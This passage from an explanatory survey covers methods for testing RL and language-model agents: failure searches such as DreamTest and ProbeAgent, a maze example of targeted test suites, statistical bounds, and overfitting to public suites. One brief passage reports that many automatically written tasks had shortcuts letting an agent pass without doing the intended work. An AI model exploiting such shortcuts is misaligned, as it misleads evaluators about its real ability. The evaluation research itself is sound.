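PRT chooses tests without using the results of earlier ones. The tester first states where the task should be hardest, such as at high starting speeds for the spacecraft. PRT places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones and favours the region the tester named. This makes it closer to a planned sweep than to a search, but it had the lowest average in three of the four tasks. In Mountain Car, the tester's guess was slightly wrong, because the failures lay to one side of the predicted region. In the humanoid task, PRT's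 advantage over QD and CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

The guesses about where an agent will fail may work for more than one agent. In the three simpler tasks, agents trained with different algorithms had clusters of failures in the regions that Lin and colleagues expected, and some scattered failures elsewhere. They also provided separate agents that could solve every failed test in these tasks, so the failed levels were not impossible.

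A search that finds no failures does not prove that the agent has none. In 19 of 20 repetitions in Mountain Car, G-Model ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure, because it concentrated on the edges of the range while the failures were near the middle. A tester who applied the 3/n bound to one of these repetitions would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.003%, when it was about 0.056%, nearly 19 times as high. The bound requires tests drawn at random from the test distribution, but a search is designed to sample differently.

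### Outdated results and repeated failures

The predictor of Uesato and colleagues learns from the starting condition and the final outcome of each episode, but training logs often record every step in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use these steps to train a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next action, what it will observe, and whether the episode will end in failure. For a new level, DreamTest generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator and gives each one a score:

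score = the sum over steps of P(the episode ends at that step) × predicted probability of failure there

Suppose a car is trying to park. An imagined episode has a 30% chance of ending at step 20, where failure is 90% likely, and a 70% chance of ending at step 50, where failure is 10% likely. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The level's score is the average of the scores of its imagined episodes.

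Xu and colleagues tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid upright and steer a small car called DonkeyCar using camera images. Each method proposed 50 levels, which the researchers then ran in the simulator. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures in the three tasks, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best search with another kind of predictor. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. In the parking task, 50 random levels produced an average of 0.5 failures.

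Xu and colleagues also warn about two problems in how researchers evaluate such methods. One is that a training log contains results from earlier versions of the agent, which may not hold for the final one. Earlier evaluations nevertheless used these results as the correct answers when measuring a predictor's accuracy. When Xu and colleagues ran the final agents on the same levels, the result changed for 2% of levels in the parking task, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for DonkeyCar.

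These percentages understate the problem because most levels in the logs were successes. Of the recorded failures that the researchers reran in the parking task, 71 (about 60%) became successes. The share was also about 60% for the humanoid and nearly 40% for DonkeyCar. Some successes became failures too, so improvement during training cannot explain every change.

Results from earlier agents can help train a predictor of the final agent's failures, though imperfectly. Given one level that the final agent failed and one that it passed, DreamTest scored the failed level higher about 80% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. A standard network trained only on levels and outcomes did so 68% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

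The other problem is that some searches start from recorded failures and may return them unchanged. Earlier evaluations counted these repeats as discoveries. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its level differs from that of every recorded failure after rounding all values to four decimal places. In DonkeyCar, DreamTest searches that started from recorded failures found only 3.8 or 4.7 new ones on average, because they spent much of their budget on repeats. Scoring 3,000 fresh random levels and running the top 50 found 12.2.

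A failure that differs only slightly from a known one can still pass this test, so the researchers also grouped failures by how the episode unfolded, such as the path of the parking car or the height of the humanoid's torso over time. They repeated the grouping with every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest's failures covered the most groups in almost every case, so its higher counts do not come only from slight variations on the same failure.

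### Testing an explanation on related tasks

A search may find many failures without showing what they have in common. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code or analysing spreadsheets. These tasks have few variables that a tester can adjust the way they would adjust a starting speed, so ProbeAgent uses a language model to write new tasks.

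When an agent fails, a language model reads the record of the agent's actions and proposes what the mistake was, what condition triggered it and what the agent should have done. ProbeAgent then creates sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. For example, an agent might calculate a total from a spreadsheet but stop before saving the required report. In a sibling task, it could have to query a database and save the answer in another format. If it again stops before saving, that supports the explanation.

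The researchers require at least three sibling tasks for a verdict. They call the mistake agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, and task-specific if it recurs in none. They tested 119 explanations:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling task | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three sibling tasks tested | 25 |

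Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only about a fifth met the criterion for agent behaviour. Reading the record of one failure is therefore a poor way to decide whether an agent has a general weakness, even when the explanation sounds plausible.

The verdicts also depend on how often the agent makes the mistake. The agent gets three attempts at each task, and a task counts if the mistake recurs in any of them. If the agent makes the mistake in 30% of attempts, it will do so at least once in 66% of sibling tasks, and with three siblings the mistake will meet the criterion about 73% of the time. If it makes the mistake in 10% of attempts, there is a 39% chance that the mistake won't appear in any of the three siblings, so a general but infrequent mistake can be labelled "task-specific".

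Automatically written tasks need to be checked. ProbeAgent first checks that a reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. Another language model then reviews the task. In 1,451 rounds of task writing, the first check rejected 349 tasks and the review rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The reference solution doesn't use these shortcuts, so running it doesn't reveal them.

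Sibling tasks show whether a mistake recurs in new contexts that contain the suspected trigger, but not whether the trigger causes it. Huang and colleagues report one pattern in which an agent that has to produce a JSON file (a common format for structured data) keeps researching until time runs out and never creates it. An agent that never creates files of any kind would fail in the same way on every sibling task that required JSON. To find out whether the format matters, a tester would have to give the agent the same tasks with a different file format and compare the results.

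## Designing a targeted test suite

When an agent misses goals in one corner of a maze, the cause may be the corner itself or the long route to it. A targeted test suite is a small set of levels that a tester chooses to separate such explanations. Building one takes eight steps:

1. State the claim and the task class it covers.
2. List the task variables.
3. Write down the rival explanations of the agent's success.
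4. Choose values for which these explanations predict different results.
5. Fix or balance the other variables.
6. Check that each level is solvable.
7. Set the number of runs in advance.
8. Report success at each value beside the average.

As an example, suppose the maze's 100 possible goal cells form a 10×10 square and the maze has no loops. The agent sees the whole maze and starts from an extra cell beside the bottom left of the square. The ten corner cells are those within three steps of the top right cell, ignoring walls. The agent solves 98% of random levels, and its developer claims that it can reach a goal anywhere in any such maze within 200 steps.

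### Rival explanations of a high score

The claim determines which levels are relevant to testing it. This claim covers every goal cell and every wall layout, so it would be refuted if the agent consistently failed when the goal was in a few particular cells, despite the 98%.

The tester can set two variables here, the goal cell and the wall layout. These determine others, such as the length of the route and the number of junctions along it. The maze size and start cell stay the same throughout the task class.

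Several explanations fit an average success rate of 98%. The agent may find the goal wherever it is. It may fail more often when the goal is in the corner, where goals were rare in training, or when the route is long. Or it may ignore the goal's location and follow the left-hand wall until it reaches the goal by chance. In a maze without loops, wall-following leads through every cell and uses each passage at most twice. This maze has 100 passages, so a wall-follower would reach any goal in fewer than 200 steps and pass every test that checks only whether the agent reaches the goal.

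One way to test a rival explanation for an agent's score is to write a program that behaves as the explanation describes and measure how high it scores. For Mountain Car, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it in 100 new episodes without using any observations. The replay averaged −104.87 points, above the −110 threshold at which the task counts as solved. A passing score therefore doesn't show that an agent responds to what it observes.

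For the maze, the explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | Goal in the corner | Goal elsewhere, equally long route | Goal elsewhere, short route | Steps taken when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the goal anywhere | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Near the minimum |
| Neglects the corner | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Near the minimum |
| Gets lost on long routes | Often fails | Often fails | Succeeds | Near the minimum |
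| Follows a wall | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Often far above the minimum |

Every corner cell is at least 16 steps from the start, so the suite needs distant goals outside the corner as well. Without them, a tester could not tell whether an agent fails on corner goals because it neglects the corner or because it has trouble with long routes. The suite also needs to record the number of steps, because an agent that just follows walls can still reach the goal.

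### A sweep and matched pairs

The tester generates ten wall layouts for a 10×10 maze and puts the goal in each of the 100 cells of every layout, which makes 1,000 levels. Using the same layouts for every goal position makes the comparison between positions fair, and using several layouts prevents a single awkward junction from determining the result for a position. Because the maze size is fixed, the results apply only to 10×10 mazes.

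The tester then adds pairs of levels that differ only in goal location. If the goal in one level is in a corner 34 steps from the start, the goal in the other is outside the corner but also 34 steps away. The two routes may still have different turns, which is one reason to repeat the comparison in many layouts.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares two policies in pairs of runs on the same scenarios, and the same arithmetic works for one policy and two goals. The difference within a pair is 1, 0 or −1, and pairs with the same result for both goals contribute nothing. Suppose the tester uses one pair in each of six layouts, and the agent misses only the corner goal every time. If location made no difference, the agent would be equally likely to miss either goal when it missed only one, so a result this one-sided, in either direction,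 would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

Gavenski and Rodrigues built a maze environment, Labyrinth, that makes such comparisons easy. A tester can place the start and goal, save the layout and edit it later. They can move the start without changing the walls, or change only the walls. In a version with a key and a door, they can move the key and leave everything else the same.

### Checking that each level has a solution

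Setting variables separately can produce impossible levels. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generated grid levels and tasks to carry out in them. Only about 3–4% of the combinations were solvable when it drew the two independently, compared with about 85% when it chose the task to suit the level.

In a maze without loops, a route leads to every cell, but a short time limit can still make a level impossible. The longest possible route in the example visits all 100 cells and takes 100 steps, so every level is possible with a limit of 200, but a limit of 50 would make some impossible. Checking that a level is possible is harder with several agents, because they can block each other. Rutherford and colleagues tested teams of four robots on levels where each robot had a clear path of its own, but two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor might still be unable to pass.

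A tester can use an exact planner to confirm that a route exists and to find the step at which an agent first goes wrong. Labyrinth's solver, for example, lists every route from start to goal and gives the best action in any state. Labyrinth also scales its reward so that the shortest route earns exactly 1, however long it is.

Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six imitation-learning methods on 100 mazes of size 5×5, with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. The methods solved between 4% and 75% of the training mazes, but at most 5% of 100 test mazes. The solver had a route through every maze, so impossible levels cannot explain these failures. With a larger network, the simplest method solved 53% of the test mazes, so they were not too hard for every imitation learner.

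### Blind spots and unfair levels

A planner knows the whole maze and its rules, but an agent may not, so a level can have a solution that the agent has no way of identifying. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a single policy should be optimal on every training and test task, which rules out such levels.

The main example is a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. If a tester changes gravity, the best action changes, but the robot's current observation doesn't reveal the new gravity. A policy that reacts only to that observation therefore can't be best in both versions of the task. The designer can fix this by adding gravity to the observation. Giving the policy a memory can also help, because it can then infer gravity from how the robot has been moving.

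The condition is stricter than necessary for tests of success. Such a test is fair if a single policy can succeed on every level, given what the agent observes. For example, suppose one of two doors is locked and the agent cannot see which. An agent with memory can try one door and then the other, so it will always get through, though it will sometimes take longer than an agent that knew which door was locked. The example maze meets the stricter condition because the agent sees both the walls and the goal, and taking the shortest route to the goal is optimal on every level.

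Training may not find such a policy even though it exists, as Irpan and Song stress. To check whether this kind of agent can learn to handle the corner, the tester can train a benchmark agent, as in the Amidar experiments. An agent trained only on corner goals could memorise the way to the corner without looking for the goal, so its success would show only that the corner isn't too hard to reach. Training the benchmark agent with the goal equally often in every cell also tests whether one policy can handle all 100 cells.

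People can serve as a further check where no planner exists:

| Check | What success shows | Why a failure may be uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | A solution exists | It isn't, if the planner's model of the task is correct |
| Benchmark agent | This kind of agent can learn the condition from what it observes | Its training may have gone badly |
| Human players | A person can solve the level from what the screen shows | The controls or the speed may not suit people |

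If the benchmark agent succeeds in the corner and the tested agent fails, the test is fair and the tested agent has a blind spot there.

### How many runs each cell needs

If the agent fails all n independent runs in a cell, the 95% upper bound on its success rate there is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the earlier formula for a clean record, with successes and failures swapped. Ten failures in ten runs give a bound of about 26%, and 30 in 30 give about 10%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists two-sided 95% Wilson intervals for ten trials, with a similar upper limit of 28% for no successes.

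Ten runs can reveal a cell where the agent always fails, but they are far too few to distinguish similar success rates. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark that uses ten episodes per task, reports a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each policy.

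The runs also have to be independent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. The same is true of layouts. Suppose a tester runs a deterministic agent ten times in each of three layouts, with the goal in the same cell. All ten runs in a layout end the same way, so the 30 runs give only three independent results. If the agent always fails, the upper bound on its success rate across layouts is 63%, not 10%. Testing it once in each of 30 layouts takes the same number of runs and does give the 10% bound.

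On physical robots, where 30 runs may be expensive, two methods can reduce the number needed to compare policies. One is a sequential test, which checks the results after each run and stops once they are decisive, using a stopping rule that accounts for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* cites one that saved up to 32% of trials. The other method is to score partial progress instead of success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a graded score.

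### False alarms among 100 cells

Testing 100 cells creates 100 chances of a false alarm. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in every cell, and the tester flags any cell with seven or fewer successes in ten runs. Each cell has a 7% chance of scoring that low, so the tester will flag about seven cells even though none is worse than the others.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability by the number of tests. To have 95% confidence in all 100 bounds at once, the tester calculates each with an error probability of 0.05%:

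| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on success, one cell chosen in advance | Upper bound that allows for 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 30 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |

The correction can change whether a policy passes. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies for a simulated car under 15 combinations of layout and noise, with 10,000 episodes each. They approved a policy for a condition only if the corrected upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. One policy failed in 4.60% of episodes in the usual layout without noise, but its corrected bound was 5.14%, so it did not pass.

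Pooling neighbouring cells also makes better use of a small number of runs, especially if the agent fails only some of the time. If it succeeded in 60% of runs in the corner, each corner cell would still have a 17% chance of showing at least eight successes in ten, so one or two of the ten cells would probably seem fine. Together, the ten cells would show about 60 successes in 100 runs. The 100 results are not independent, because routes to neighbouring cells often share most of their length and one wrong turn can make them all fail. The tester should therefore calculate a success rate for the corner in each layout and judge the uncertainty from how much that rate varies between layouts.

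The tester has to define the groups before seeing the results, for example as 25 patches of 2×2 cells, plus any region that a rival explanation singles out. Grouping the cells where the agent happened to fail exaggerates the problem, as does selecting the worst levels by their first results. Large groups can hide a problem, because a single cell where the agent always fails is averaged with neighbouring cells where it does well.

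The most reliable protection is to retest suspected cells on fresh layouts and judge them by the new results alone. For the agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a flagged cell has only a 0.2% chance of showing 21 or fewer successes in 30 new runs. Retesting also makes the correction for multiple tests milder. If the sweep flags ten cells, the second stage has ten tests instead of 100, and 30 failures in 30 runs give an upper bound on the success rate of 16% instead of 22%.

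### Reporting the maze results

The complete test of the example maze takes 1,600 runs besides the random ones. The sweep uses 1,000, the ten corner cells in 30 new layouts use 300, and their matched partners use another 300. An agent that always fails in the corner and succeeds 99% of the time elsewhere would typically produce these results:

| Test | Successes |
|---|---|
| Random levels from the generator | 490 of 500 (98%) |
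| Sweep, 90 cells outside the corner | 891 of 900 (99%) |
| Sweep, ten corner cells | 0 of 100 |
| New layouts, ten corner cells | 0 of 300 |
| New layouts, matched goals outside the corner | 297 of 300 (99%) |

A heatmap of all 100 cells, showing the number of runs in each, belongs beside this table. The 98% figure is accurate, but the developer's claim is false. Long routes don't explain the failure, because the agent reaches equally distant goals outside the corner. If its routes are close to the shortest possible, it isn't following a wall either. The agent also succeeds in the other three corners in the sweep, so the failure can't be explained by the two outer walls alone.

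The report should also record how the agent failed. GS and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if the car did not complete its task or exceeded a limit on unsafe behaviour. A policy trained with PPO failed in 20% of episodes in the usual layout and 91% in mildly changed ones. It completed its task every time in both, so all these failures were safety violations. A tester who recorded only task completion would have reported 100% success. In the layouts labelled "hard", the policy failed in 68% of episodes, which is less often than in the mildly changed ones. Testers therefore need results at each value, because their own idea of difficulty may not predict how often the agent fails.

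### Suites for more than one agent

A search for one agent's failures produces levels that may not trouble any other agent. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, propose selecting levels with a whole set of trained policies. They run every policy on each candidate level and apply three criteria:

- **Solvability:** at least one policy must pass.
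- **Difficulty:** the more policies fail, the higher the level's score.
- **Diversity:** the method sorts levels into groups by how much the policies' observations vary and how confident the policies are in their actions. It keeps only the hardest level in each group.

They tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games, counting a policy as failing if its episode ended within ten steps. They selected levels using 15 policies and tested the resulting suites on 20 others of similar strength. In Breakout, levels found by a search against a single policy made only 23.5% of the other policies fail on average, so most of those failures were specific to one policy. Using 15 policies to select from the same candidate levels raised that figure by about 17 percentage points. In the other games, the increase was roughly 5 to 10 points.

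The solvability criterion removed many levels. In Space Invaders, only 38% of the failures found by attacking a single policy had a known solution, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were impossible. But the criterion also discards solvable levels that none of the 15 policies solved, which would reveal a blind spot that the policies share. An exact planner, where one exists, would keep these levels.

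Choosing only the hardest levels produced a narrow suite. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest levels averaged 2.3 different observations per level, compared with 30.9 for the diverse selection. In Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the hardest levels. In Breakout, however, the diverse selection covered slightly fewer observations than the hardest levels did. Adding selection policies made the suites harder, but each addition had less effect than the last, while the computation required rose in proportion to the number of policies.

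A reusable suite can show that many policies fail on a level, but not why they fail. To explain the failure, a tester needs matched levels.

### Estimating success and finding failures

Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary, so results on them do not represent general performance. The objection is correct if someone reports the average over a targeted suite as the agent's success rate. In the example, the agent succeeds in 297 of the 600 runs in the confirmation stage, and this 49.5% average reflects only how many corner goals the tester chose to include.

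Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured the conflict between the two aims. They used published results of language-model agents on ten benchmarks, and asked how well different ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks would have worked. None of the 14 main strategies used the results of any agent to choose tasks. Three of them performed as follows on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that costs about $225 to run in full:

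| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Error in estimated success rate | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| In turn from categories of task | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 |
| Hardest first, as rated by a language model | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 |

(All figures are medians over 13 agents.)

Choosing the hardest tasks found almost twice as many failures as random sampling but badly underestimated the agents' performance. Sampling from categories such as the software project and the length of the description gave the best estimate here, and on five of the ten benchmarks, but it was not reliably better than random sampling. On a set of programming-contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling.

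A tester who wants to measure average performance and also find failures should draw a random sample of levels for the average and choose a separate set to look for failures. The cost of each level matters as well as the number of levels, since the tasks rated hardest cost nearly twice as much to run.

Results for each category of task can suggest what to test next. Among Django tasks that did not mention an error message, Asgari and colleagues found that one agent failed 9 of 59 with short descriptions and 7 of 14 with long ones. They sorted existing tasks rather than varying the length themselves, so the longer tasks may have been harder for other reasons. To test the effect of length itself, someone would have to lengthen a description without changing the repair.

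### Variables and interactions that the tester missed

A suite can only test variables that someone thought of, so it helps to have several people list them separately. Lam and colleagues asked seven graduate students who knew reinforcement learning, but not the agent, to write rules that its predictions in a strategy game should obey. The students spent about 90 minutes each and wrote 126 rules in total, of which 16 rested on mistaken assumptions. About two thirds of the others did not come from the examples the students had received, and some were of kinds the researchers had not considered. The usable rules fell into 15 categories, but each student covered fewer than seven on average.

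Random tests can reveal that the sweep left out a variable, but they don't identify it. The tester can use the sweep's success rates to predict the success rate for any distribution of goals, in this case 98%, or 490 of 500 new random levels. Suppose the agent solves only 450. The difference is far too large for chance, so something that varies in the random levels but not in the sweep must affect success. To find it, the tester can compare the failed levels with the solved ones, or search for failures while allowing anything in the level to change.

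A tester can use a covering array to catch failures that need a combination of values, but for a suspected blind spot it is often practical to test every combination. Suppose four other variables, such as colour scheme and wall thickness, have two values each. They make 16 combinations, so repeating one matched pair in each takes 32 levels. Over 30 layouts this takes 960 runs and shows whether the agent fails under every combination when the goal is in the corner, or only under some. Variables that nobody suspects can take random values, chosen independently of the goal's location so that they do not favour one cell over another.

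### When developers know the suite

Once a suite is public, developers can train on its levels, deliberately or by accident. Labyrinth reduces the risk of accidental reuse by computing a fingerprint of each layout and rejecting any already in the training, validation or test set. This catches only exact copies. Gavenski and Rodrigues note that two different small mazes can have the same path from start to goal, in which case an agent could reuse a memorised route.

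A developer can also overfit a suite without training on it. If 50 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 90% and their errors are independent, a developer who tests each on the same 100 levels and keeps the best will see it score about 96%. One of Gavenski and Rodrigues's methods showed a larger gap, solving 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes. They took this as evidence that the method had not learned to navigate, though the cause of the gap is unknown.

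Testers can solve both problems by publishing the recipe and keeping the levels secret. For the example maze, the recipe would state the size, the goal cells, the matching rule and the number of runs, and the tester would generate new layouts for each evaluation. Developers can use an older set to find and fix faults. If the agent then scored much higher on the old set than on the new one, that would show that they had fitted it to particular levels.

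New layouts do not help if developers have trained the agent on the situation that the hypothesis concerns. After reading the report on the maze, a developer might add many corner goals to the training levels. This is sensible, just as it is sensible to train on levels that distinguish a goal from its proxy. But success in the corner would then show only that the agent can reach places where it has practised. To find out whether the repair generalises, the developer could add goals in five of the ten corner cells and leave the other five for the tester. If the developer does not reserve any cells, the tester has to find other values that were rare in training and that the developer's claim covers, such as a start cell on the opposite side or a larger maze.
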